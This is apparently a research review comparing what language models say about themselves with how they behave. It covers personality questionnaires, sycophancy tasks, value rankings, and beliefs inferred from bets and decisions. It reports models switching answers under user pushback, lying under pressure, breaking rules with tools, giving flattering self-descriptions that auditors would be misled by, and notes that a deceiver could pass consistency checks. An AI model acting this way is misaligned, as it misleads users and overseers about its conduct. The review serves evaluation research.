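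Tosato and colleagues rewrote their items to suit language models. An item about being depressed, for example, became "Focuses on negative aspects", and one about saying whatever gets results became "Truth is secondary to reaching a goal". When the order of the items changed, the answers varied about as much as they had with the original wording, so unsuitable wording probably doesn't cause most of the instability. However, the researchers acknowledge that nobody has validated the new items, and they did not separate trait from bias. The policy statements that Ceron and colleagues used also make sense for a model, and models still did worse than people on negations. Even if human items don't suit models, a model's existing scores on them still don't describe its character.

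Researchers may be able to fix some of this without writing new items. Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the scale for every item made little difference, which makes sense because the scale still runs the same way throughout. They propose reversing it for a random half of the items, so that "strongly agree" is sometimes 1 and sometimes 5, but no one has yet tested this. A bias towards high numbers would then cancel out, although a bias towards the word "agree" would not.

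A larger change is to stop asking models about themselves. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how pleasant, moral or concrete each word is. Because every model rated every word five times, they could split the variation in ratings into four parts: what all the models agreed on about a word, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's distinctive ratings of particular words, and noise. Unlike the comparison of personality scores, this design also measures what the models share.

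On average, agreement among the models accounted for 32.1% of the variation in ratings, and views particular to each model accounted for 16.9%. A model's unusual ratings on one quality were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other 13 than from another model's. So models can differ in stable ways that response bias does not explain. But they differed least on pleasantness, the quality closest to an attitude of favour or disfavour, where particular views accounted for only 4.8% of the variation. The models largely agreed on which words are pleasant, and they could all have learned this from the same kind of text, as a fact about how people use words, without being disposed to favour anything. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether a model's unusual ratings predict how it behaves in other tasks.

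## Comparing what models say about themselves with what they do

A model can describe itself the same way however a question is worded and still be wrong about what it does, so researchers need to measure its behaviour separately. In 2025, Pengrui Han and colleagues compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks. The models answered related questionnaire items consistently, but their answers did not predict what they did in the tasks.

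### Items about a trait and items about an act

Two features of that study could have hidden a real connection. It used the Big Five personality dimensions, which are so broad that they rarely correlate with a particular act above 0.20 even in people. It also gave the questionnaire and the tasks in separate sessions, so a model could not see what it had said about itself. The same group varied both features in a second study. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on four tasks:

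- Risk-taking: in a card game, the model decides how many cards to turn over when some bring rewards and others penalties.
- Sycophancy: the model answers a moral dilemma, reads someone else's conflicting opinion and answers again. The measure is how often it switches.
- Honesty: the model answers factual questions, states its confidence, and states it again on review. The measures are how well its confidence matches its accuracy and how much it changes.
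- Implicit bias: a text version of the Implicit Association Test measures how closely the model's word associations follow stereotypes in six areas.

For each task, the researchers compared Big Five items with items about the specific behaviour, which they adapted from the theory of planned behaviour. A personality item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The behaviour-specific version is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

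The specific items asked about one of two policies for the task, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. Kocielnik and colleagues ran each policy under 27 combinations of random seed, system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks each token). This gave about 54 observations for each model and task. They scored how closely the model's behaviour fitted the policy in the questionnaire, then correlated that score with the model's answers.

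These correlations therefore compare prompt conditions within one model. They show whether the model follows a policy more closely in conditions where it endorses that policy more strongly, but not whether a model that calls itself cautious is more cautious than other models.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same session, the specific items had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks. For the best Big Five traits, the correlation on the same tasks was only 0.06 to 0.07. Across 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three correlations were statistically significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected. Noisy answers probably don't explain this, because when the researchers gave the models characters to play, their answers to the Big Five items were about as internally consistent as people's.

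Kocielnik and colleagues describe 0.40 as matching the human level, which Armitage and Conner's review put at about 0.47. But the human figure compares different people with one another, while the 0.40 compares one model with itself under different settings. The 0.40 average also leaves out implicit bias, which they tested as a behaviour outside the theory's scope. Including it lowers the average to 0.25.

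The design also favours the specific items, because they name the policy the researchers scored the behaviour against and the personality items don't. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that naming the behaviour is the advantage they wanted to test. But an item about a policy can also suggest the policy, so in a shared session the answers may reflect a tendency the model already had, or the questionnaire may have prompted the behaviour.

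### Moving the questionnaire to another session

To separate these possibilities, Kocielnik and colleagues ran the task in a fresh session with the same temperature, seed and system prompt but without the questionnaire. They also checked how well the self-reports from the two arrangements correlated with each other, and did the same for the behaviour.

| Task | Self-report with behaviour, same session | Self-report with behaviour, separate sessions | Self-report across the two arrangements | Behaviour across the two arrangements |
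|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared. The models described themselves in much the same way in both versions of the task but behaved differently. If the questionnaire had been a poor measure of a settled tendency to give way, the self-reports should have varied while the behaviour stayed the same. Since the other settings matched, the most likely cause of the change in behaviour is the text that was visible in only one version.

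Random behaviour would also produce a correlation near zero, but some models reversed their behaviour systematically. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 hardly ever gave way to the other person's opinion when the questionnaire was in the same conversation, but gave way most of the time when it wasn't. Their sycophantic behaviour in the two arrangements correlated at about −0.9. Someone who tested them only in a single conversation would have concluded that they were independent-minded and described themselves accurately.

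The questionnaire changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. The experiment can't show whether the models' own answers or the wording of the questions caused the change, because one arrangement included both and the other included neither.

The correlation between self-report and behaviour held up better for honesty on average, but few models were close to that average. In separate sessions, three models had correlations of 0.86, 0.95 and 0.97 on this task, while seven others were at 0.15 or below. Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

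Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the test with 30 character descriptions, because changes of temperature and seed might give a model nothing stable to report, whereas a character gives it more of an identity to carry between sessions. The characters changed the models' self-reports more than their behaviour. The self-reports generally became more stable across sessions, and in half of the cases they also varied more from character to character. But no model that had lost the link between self-report and behaviour recovered it, and the honesty correlation in separate sessions fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

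### A stable correlation in the wrong direction

On implicit bias, the models' associations were nearly identical with and without the visible text, and their stated intentions were fairly stable too. But the two were strongly negatively correlated: the more strongly the models endorsed a policy, the less their behaviour tended to fit it.

Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to an effect reported in people, in which trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it. Their scoring also allows a simpler explanation. Suppose a model strongly endorses categorizing without bias and only weakly endorses going with its first intuition, but gives the same stereotyped associations whichever policy the questionnaire mentions. Its behaviour will fit the unbiased policy badly and the intuitive policy well, so endorsement and fit will correlate negatively even though endorsing the unbiased policy did not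 make the model more biased.

One of the researchers' checks fits this explanation. Within each setting, they subtracted the scores for one policy from the scores for the other, using the raw measure of bias rather than its fit with the policy. The strong negative correlation became a weak positive one of 0.16. The same check raised the same-session correlation for risk-taking from 0.22 to 0.46 but reduced the one for sycophancy to −0.02. The correlation for honesty became negative, at −0.37, although the researchers argue that the two honesty policies (matching confidence to accuracy and keeping confidence steady) are not opposites, so the difference between their scores means little.

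Whichever explanation is right, the implicit-bias result shows that a model's account of itself can be stable without being accurate. The models had a persistent tendency and gave a fairly persistent account of their intentions, but that account would have misled an auditor who believed it.

### Comparing one model with another

People often use questionnaires to compare models, for example to learn which of two is more cautious, and correlations within a single model can't tell them that. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) examines this kind of comparison. It uses a questionnaire designed for language models, so the gap between self-report and behavior can't be explained by human questionnaires being unsuited to them.

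Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviours researchers have documented in models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, in separate sessions. He then used factor analysis, which groups items whose answers vary together, and found five groups. Models that score high on "responsiveness" describe themselves as adaptable and engaged, and those high on "deference" as staying within the request and withholding judgement. Models high on "guardedness" describe themselves as cautious and ready to refuse, those high on "boldness" as original and opinionated, and those high on "verbosity" as prone to preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help. All five scales had a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, of at least 0.93.

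To measure behaviour, he collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary user requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three language models rated all 2,500.

| Scale | Self-report with human ratings | Human ratings with model judges' ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
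| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The ratings were noisy but good enough to detect a strong relationship. With a reliability of 0.62 for guardedness, perfectly accurate self-reports could correlate with the ratings at up to about 0.78. People and model judges also agreed fairly well about which models were guarded, so there were real differences to report, but the models' own descriptions did not match them. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but human raters placed it slightly above average.

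Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 71% of the highest value that the ratings and the questionnaire could have produced. But the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of this size would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), though it did somewhat better at predicting unrequested offers of help (0.35). The self-reports may therefore partly reflect how much a model adds to its answers, but not how long those answers are.

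Contreras concludes that the gap between what models say and what they do comes from self-report itself, not from borrowed human vocabulary. His case against vocabulary as the cause is good, but his questionnaire's direct statements and multiple-choice scenarios ranked the models in unrelated orders on the same tendencies (an average correlation of −0.07). If two kinds of self-report disagree this much, at least one would have failed to predict behaviour, however well the researchers measured that behaviour. The behavioural evidence is also thin, with only four requests designed to bring out each tendency.

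The model judges are another reason for caution. Self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. This result rests on a single test that was only just significant. Still, a researcher who checked self-reports only against a model judge might have found this scale well supported. A common standard for what a good assistant sounds like may shape both how models describe themselves and how they grade others.

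### General tendencies and single cases

A description such as "I tend to be careful" covers a range of situations, so a single careless act does not refute it. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, which compares what 25 models say about their advice with the advice they give.

The researchers took statements from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote them as statements about what advice to give. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that upset people try to do this. From each of 155 such statements they generated 16 scenarios in which a user must choose between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. After human checks, 2,262 scenarios remained, and ten people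 chose their preferred action in each one. The models gave free-text answers but had to choose one action.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-reports only with scenarios in which fewer than 70% of a human panel agreed on what to do. Where nearly everyone agrees, the situation may override a model's general tendency. For example, a model may truthfully say that it recommends considering the other person's point of view, and still advise against it when that point of view is harmful. The threshold excluded even some scenarios where a model's advice seemed clearly impulsive. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking at once, while everyone on the panel preferred to wait.

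Even in those scenarios, the self-reports poorly predicted what the models recommended. Every model rated itself below the midpoint on impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the midpoint of a rating scale is not equivalent to a 50% rate. As Campbell argued about LaPiere's hoteliers, how often someone acts on a tendency depends on how easy the situation makes it. If the impulsive option is attractive in most of the scenarios, a model that is cautious by ordinary standards could recommend it 55% of the time.

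Ranking the models against each other avoids this problem, since every model faced the same scenarios. If the self-reports were accurate, the models that described themselves as more impulsive should at least have given more impulsive advice than the others. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that they often did not. Each model's score also combined many scenarios, so the result doesn't depend on a few unlucky choices.

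### Whether the description is about the model at all

A model's self-report may predict its behaviour without drawing on self-knowledge. A model trained on a lot of text about chatbots could predict that chatbots give way to insistent users, and it would be right about itself because it is a typical chatbot. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this in *Strangers to Themselves* by also asking each model about "capable AI agents in general".

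The researchers measured how often models did particular things in nine evaluations, including ones on sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using software tools. Each evaluation had many conditions. For sycophancy, each condition was an exam subject, and they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in that subject when the user pushed back. The models then estimated these rates. The researchers tested 12 configurations: six small or medium-sized models, and three leading models run both with and without extended reasoning.

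| What the researchers used to predict the model's behaviour | Average correlation with its measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its estimates about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its estimates about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its estimates about AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' estimates about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
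| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

When models were given only a description of the situation, their estimates of their own behaviour were almost useless. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, estimated that it would cave in 0% of the time in every exam subject. Estimates improved when models saw the actual questions, but they were just as good when models were asked about AI agents in general instead of themselves. A model's estimates about itself also fitted other models' behaviour (0.25) nearly as well as its own (0.27).

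Asking models about "you" instead of AI agents in general lowered the rate they gave by about 15 percentage points where a high rate was harmful. The leading models were not detectably better at describing themselves, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

A lack of differences between models could produce the same result, since a model has nothing distinctive to report if it behaves like all the others. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that this is nearly the case for which exam subjects models find hard, where only about 4% of the reliable variation is specific to a model. But the share was as high as 97% in the evaluations of rule-breaking with software tools, and self-report did no better there. (Models that saw the exact questions in those evaluations still saw only the start of a long task, so the forecast was also harder.)

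Kocielnik and colleagues did not include this control, so general knowledge of chatbots could explain part of the honesty correlation that remained in separate sessions.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. Researchers have borrowed these terms for language models. But while economists usually infer revealed preferences from real purchases, researchers typically infer a model's from its answers to hypothetical dilemmas, so the evidence for both kinds of preference is text that the model writes on request.

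Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, showed how much the measured gap depends on the options a model has. They studied 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To measure stated preferences, they had 24 models compare pairs of values in the abstract. To measure revealed preferences, they had the models choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas, and counted each choice for the values behind the chosen action and against those behind the other. They then compared each model's two resulting rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

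When models had to pick a side every time, the correlation between their answers to abstract questions and their choices in dilemmas varied widely from model to model. The researchers then allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers to the abstract questions and left those answers out of the ranking. Correlations rose across the models, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, correlations fell to around zero or below for many models.

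An invented example shows how allowing neutral answers can raise the correlation. Suppose each value takes part in 15 comparisons, and a model has a definite preference in only five of those involving truthfulness, which truthfulness wins, and in only five of those involving creativity, which creativity loses. If the model can answer "depends" to the rest, truthfulness wins 100% of the comparisons that count and creativity wins none. If it has to choose, it may settle the other ten for each value by some habit, such as picking whichever value comes first. Truthfulness might win three of its ten that way and creativity nine. Creativity would then have the higher overall win rate, 9/15 against 8/15, even though the model's definite preferences favor truthfulness.

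The correlation instead fell because some models gave neutral answers to nearly all of the dilemmas. If a model takes a side in only 1% of 3,000 dilemmas, its ranking of 16 values is based on 30 choices and is mostly chance. A correlation near zero then means that the choices contain too little information to rank the values, not that the model acts against its stated values.

These figures measure different things, so none of them is the true size of the gap. When neutral answers are allowed only in the abstract questions, the correlation shows whether a model's definite priorities carry over to cases where it has to act, which is useful to know about a system that will have to act. When neutral answers are allowed everywhere, many of the models turn out to have no complete ranking of values, and forcing them to choose will produce one anyway. An answer of "depends" may accurately reflect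 the lack of a complete ranking, or post-training may have taught the model to answer moral questions that way.

### Ratings, choices and free writing

Mahajan and colleagues compared abstract questions with concrete dilemmas, so the situation changed along with the type of answer. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) held the situation constant. They took 5,144 situations from four existing collections and presented each one in several ways to 35 configurations, each a particular model with fixed settings. The model rated each possible response separately, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote its own answer without seeing any options. It also completed a standard 40-item questionnaire about human values, unrelated to the situations.

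A model's rating of a response is some evidence of whether it will choose that response over another. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to test this, mostly because models without post-training often failed to reply in the required format. Among those 17, the typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. All 17 tended to choose the higher-rated response in every collection of situations, and ten passed all the checks the researchers had set in advance.

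The link between a model's ratings and its free writing is much less certain. The researchers converted all the responses into scores on ten basic values. The ranking of values from a model's ratings had a median correlation of 0.73 with the ranking from its choices, but only 0.43 with the ranking from its free answers. The correlation between the value questionnaire and the free answers was 0.04, based on 14 configurations. In one situation, GLM-4.7 rated a response about support and financial advice highest, but it consistently chose a different response when it had to choose between the options, and its own answer dealt with legal options and safety.

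The models may write according to different values from the ones they endorse. But another program has to score the values in each free answer, and the programs gave different results. One detected no values in almost half of the answers, while the others detected some in about 97%. Human annotators agreed with one another only moderately. No configuration met the researchers' standard for coverage of the free answers in all four collections, and they treat the comparison between endorsed values and free answers as unmeasured, not as evidence of a mismatch.

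The strongest link, which did not depend on value scores, was between a model's free answers and its later choices. When the researchers later offered models a choice between their own free answer and a ready-made one, all 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own, with a median of 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always the ready-made answer) to 1 (always their own). This shows continuity across sessions, but not necessarily in values, because a model could prefer its own answer for its style or level of detail. Models often chose their own answer even when the values in it differed from those in their ratings.

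These results apply to models whose weights are public. *GYROval* (2026) notes that STONIC excluded proprietary systems because part of the study examined the models' internal states.

### Where the failures lie

When what a model says doesn't match what it does, the cause may be a flaw in how either was measured, a difference in what the two measures test, or the model itself. The mismatch counts against the model only to the extent that the other explanations can be ruled out.

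Some of the mismatches come from measurement problems. In *Mind the Gap*, the correlations were near zero when models could be neutral throughout because the rankings were built on too few choices. The weak link between ratings and free writing in STONIC depends partly on programs that identify different values in the same text. Neither result is good evidence that a model's behavior differs from its stated positions.

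Other gaps between what models say and what they do come from comparing things that don't correspond. The Big Five items were about character in general, while the tasks concerned specific acts under specific policies. The value questionnaire described people whose lives were unrelated to the situations in which the models wrote. Ajzen and Fishbein's matching rule predicts weak correlations in both cases, as it would if the subjects were people.

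The sycophancy result is harder to explain in these ways. The questionnaire items described the behaviour, and the models answered them in much the same way in both arrangements, but the behaviour changed once the models could no longer see the questionnaire. The self-reports therefore did not reflect a disposition that operated without it. Guardedness is a similar but less certain case, because Contreras's two formats gave different results. The flattering shift that Blandfort and Pawar found also comes from the models, since the questions differed only in whether they were about "you" or about AI agents in general.

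The models that failed to describe themselves accurately still had tendencies that could be measured or observed. Their implicit-bias scores hardly changed between sessions, and people could see which models were guarded. In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* (2026), Tim Hua and colleagues ranked the values that models expressed when two values conflicted, then used the rankings to predict comparisons that had not been used to build them. The predictions were right 62% of the time for the least predictable model and 88% for the most predictable, compared with 50% by chance. Some models therefore have priorities steady enough to predict their other answers, even though their self-descriptions are a poor guide to those priorities.

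## Inferring a model's beliefs from many of its choices

A model's choices can predict its other choices even when its descriptions of itself don't, as Hua and colleagues found with values. Researchers have applied the same idea to factual beliefs. They suppose that many of a model's answers depend on one hidden quantity, its degree of confidence that something is true. They estimate this confidence from some of the answers and check whether it predicts the rest. The predictions will fail if each kind of question yields a different estimate.

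The statements in these studies also differ from the questionnaire answers in what they are about. When a model puts a patient's risk of kidney disease at 15%, it is making a claim about the patient rather than about itself.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile from an American health survey, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second area, it read the record of a game of Werewolf, whose players have secret roles, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

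The researchers asked 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the unknown fact was, to be answered as a number, on a verbal scale or by choosing a range. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these let the model choose its own standard for deciding. In the other twelve, the researchers implied a standard by telling the model to act above a certain probability, stating how much worse one possible error would be than the other, or offering a bet.

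Suppose a bet wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. On average, it gains points if the probability of disease is above 1/(r + 1). The researchers used bets that won 2, 4, 9 or 19 points, which have thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and matched the other two versions of the question to these bets. Someone who puts the risk at 15% should therefore accept the 9-point bet, refuse the 4-point bet, and make the corresponding decisions when the question mentions thresholds or costs.

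Their rule linking the hidden belief to each decision is

logit Pr(action) = a + b × logit(belief)

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50% and negative below it. The number b measures how sharply the model's choices respond to its belief, and a measures how ready it is to act in general. Smolin and Wilder estimated a and b separately for each decision, and required b to be positive so that a stronger belief always makes action more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(belief) = −a/b, so this is the threshold it uses in effect. To put the hidden belief on an ordinary probability scale, they assumed that the model's stated probabilities scatter around it.

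For example, suppose that a is 1.39 and b is 2 for the bet that wins 2 points. If the model's belief is 20%, its logit is −1.39 and the right-hand side is 1.39 − 2.78 = −1.39, so the model accepts the bet 20% of the time. If its belief is 50%, the right-hand side is 1.39 and it accepts 80% of the time. Its threshold is 33.3%, which equals the bet's break-even probability.

Suppose a second model has the same b but an a of 0, which puts its threshold at 50%. With a belief of 40%, it accepts the bet only 31% of the time, which is too cautious because the bet would win 0.2 points on average. But its choices still follow its belief, and an observer who had learned its a and b could predict them as accurately as the first model's.

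Smolin and Wilder estimated these numbers on some of the cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred the belief from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the inferred belief accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or using a more flexible rule did not detectably improve the predictions.

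The kind of response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured could not produce these scores by itself. Concordance compares a model's answers to one question across many cases, so a model that accepted every bet would leave no pairs to rank. A general readiness to accept bets would only raise *a*.

The scores are weaker evidence of whether the belief is distinctive to the model. Almost any competent reader would give higher estimates and recommend screening for an old patient with high blood pressure and diabetes. Predicting one model's decisions from another model's stated probabilities would show how much of the agreement comes from the case itself. This matters less for beliefs than for personality traits, because two doctors who reach the same diagnosis from the same chart each still hold that belief.

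### New questions, new areas and a single stated probability

An observer who has to learn a new a and b for every question needs many examples of each. Smolin and Wilder therefore also tried a stricter rule:

logit Pr(action) = a + b × (logit(belief) − logit(threshold))

Here the threshold is the one the prompt implies, and the same a and b apply to all three versions of the decision. The researchers fitted this rule to two of the versions and predicted the third, did the same with the three areas, and finally did both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the choices almost perfectly and accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. Weaker models' choices were noticeably harder to predict.

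The thresholds the models effectively used suggest why. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted, came closest to the instructed thresholds in all three versions. The weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet, like the cautious bettor in the example. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could make this caution reasonable. They suggest that a weaker model may act on a degree of belief without representing it as a probability and comparing that with a stated threshold.

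They also tested how much predictive performance an observer loses by asking only for a probability. For the best models, the stated probability alone retained over 90% of the above-chance performance of all the other answers together. If those answers gave a concordance of 0.90, for example, where chance is 0.5, the stated probability would give at least 0.86. On questions like these, a capable model's statement is a good measure of the belief that its decisions reflect. This is useful for tests of lying such as MASK, where researchers need to establish what a model believes before they can call a contrary statement a lie. An interpretationist, who attributes beliefs where they predict behaviour well, would also take the result as evidence that the model has the belief.

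### Beliefs that form during reasoning

The prompts told the models to reason before answering, and a model can reason differently each time. Smolin and Wilder therefore tested whether instances of the same model come to different beliefs about the same case. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases, without asking for a probability. They then generated five independent probability estimates from each piece, which gave 750 estimates per model in each area.

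If the estimates that follow one piece of reasoning cluster around 10% and those that follow another cluster around 25%, the two instances had already diverged before either gave a number. The intraclass correlation measures how far this happens:

share due to reasoning = variance between pieces / (variance between pieces + variance within pieces)

Shared reasoning text typically explained about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case. The rest arose after that text, as the model drew different tokens. This figure excludes differences between patients, so it does not mean that half of what a model believes about patients is due to chance.

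In a second experiment, the researchers used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better, sometimes much better, than answers that followed different reasoning. But the latter usually still had some predictive value, so the instances' beliefs were similar but not identical.

One can therefore attribute a belief to the model in the sense that its weights dispose it to estimate roughly a certain value for a given patient. An instance whose reasoning leads to a higher estimate will tend to act on that one instead. Averaging over many sessions is a good way to predict what the model usually does, but the reasoning in a session is a better guide to the next decision in that session.

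The experiment covered only two models, neither among the strongest tested. It also can't distinguish an instance's belief from its tendency to stay consistent with text already in its context. A follow-up could present the same reasoning as somebody else's and check whether the model still acts on it.

### When bets contradict stated probabilities

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found a much looser connection between statements and choices. Seven models estimated the probability of future events in 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then received an imaginary $100 to bet on the same questions, at prices based on the site's forecasts. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on Yes if the price implies 45%. No model bet in line with its stated beliefs more than 79%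 of the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs in a majority of cases. When the goal required the models to match the size of a bet to their confidence, most ended up further from their ideal bets than if they had bet nothing.

Capability probably explains part of the difference from Smolin and Wilder's results. The seven models date from 2024 and 2025 and include some small ones, and Smolin and Wilder's weaker models also bet badly. But GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash all bet perfectly on a fair coin at a skewed price, so they could do the calculation. GPT-4o's confidence apparently didn't guide its bets, but it did guide its behaviour in another of Pal and colleagues' tests, in which a user challenged the model's answers. The more confident GPT-4o was in an answer, the more often it kept it (an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro).

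The design of the betting task could explain this. The market price appeared only in the betting prompt, which also instructed the model to form its own estimate of the probability before betting. This new estimate could differ from the first. Moving partway towards the price would not change the side of the bet, since an estimate that went from 60% to 50% would still be above a price of 45%. But reasoning through the question again could put the estimate on the other side of the price, especially if the first estimate was already close to it.

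Random shifts of this kind would bring agreement down towards 50% but not below it, so if the GPT models really did worse than chance, there must have been a systematic cause. One possible cause is the wording of the prompt. The sample prompt that Pal and colleagues print for a Metaculus question contains a worked example of a bet on Yes but none of a bet on No, whereas their coin-toss prompt had one of each. A model that copied the example would bet on Yes too often, whatever it believed and whichever goal the prompt set. Pal and colleagues found that the models' bets under two different goals agreed closely (a correlation of about 85% to 90%), and they conclude that the models' actions are consistent with one another but not with their beliefs, but a habit of betting on Yes would produce the same agreement.

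Models may also misunderstand the language of betting. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 in 81% of cases when prompted briefly for fair odds on its own answers. Taken literally, those odds would mean it was no more confident in those answers than in a coin toss.

The two studies also score choices differently. In their main test, Smolin and Wilder estimate each model's threshold from its behaviour, so they count the cautious bettor in the example as predictable. Pal and colleagues compare each bet with the ideal one, so they would count that bettor's refusals as errors. Smolin and Wilder's method therefore makes the weaker models look better than Pal and colleagues' would, but the difference matters less for the strongest models, whose thresholds were close to the correct ones.

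All three factors probably contribute, but for the GPT models the betting task seems the most likely main cause, because GPT-4o did so well on the coin toss and under challenge. Giving Smolin and Wilder's models the Metaculus questions, and showing them the price both when they state a probability and when they bet, would test this directly.

### Decisions that contain more than the stated belief

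A third study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found that models' stated probabilities were mostly good but incomplete summaries of the information in their decisions. The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. In one session they asked the model for the probability of a condition, and in another they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

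The first test uses the patients' true diagnoses. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk but then diagnoses the condition in some of them. If those patients have it more often than the others, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities don't. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though mostly by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 5% to 6% for the GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

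Yamin and colleagues describe a rational agent that fails this test as knowing more than it says. But noise could produce the same result even if the model conceals nothing. If a model reasons somewhat differently in each session, its stated probability and its decision contain different errors, so the two together predict the outcome better than either does alone. Smolin and Wilder's results support this explanation. When they inferred each belief from all 16 answers, which averages out some of the noise, the decisions of highly capable models added little information about the true outcome.

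The second test is whether decisions shift steadily towards diagnosing the condition as the stated risk rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, the results were inconclusive in six, and they did not in one, Llama 4 Scout's decisions about children with fever. A model that passed both tests would behave, on those cases, just like someone who held the stated belief. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

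A model can act on its stated probabilities even when they contradict one another. If it puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%, a bettor can profit from it whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found such contradictions in the forecasts of 15 models. They were usually small in GPT-OSS-120B, the first model it examined. That model's answers to 14 questions about a stock on a given day allowed an average profit of about 0.2% of the money staked, and the profit reached 1% in only six of 100 cases.

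Such contradictions don't show whether the model's underlying beliefs are incoherent or the method of asking fails to elicit them accurately. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes both possibilities. Yamin and colleagues also found that models whose decisions closely matched their stated probabilities did not necessarily have probabilities that were consistent with one another. People's probabilities are often inconsistent too, and few would conclude that people have no beliefs.

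### Good conclusions, poorly reported grounds

A model may report its conclusions, such as a stated probability, more accurately than its reasons for them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. In one set of problems, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Other sets concerned public policies and software. Each option was better than the other in at least one respect, so every choice involved a trade-off. The researchers tested four models, each in a thinking and a non-thinking setting.

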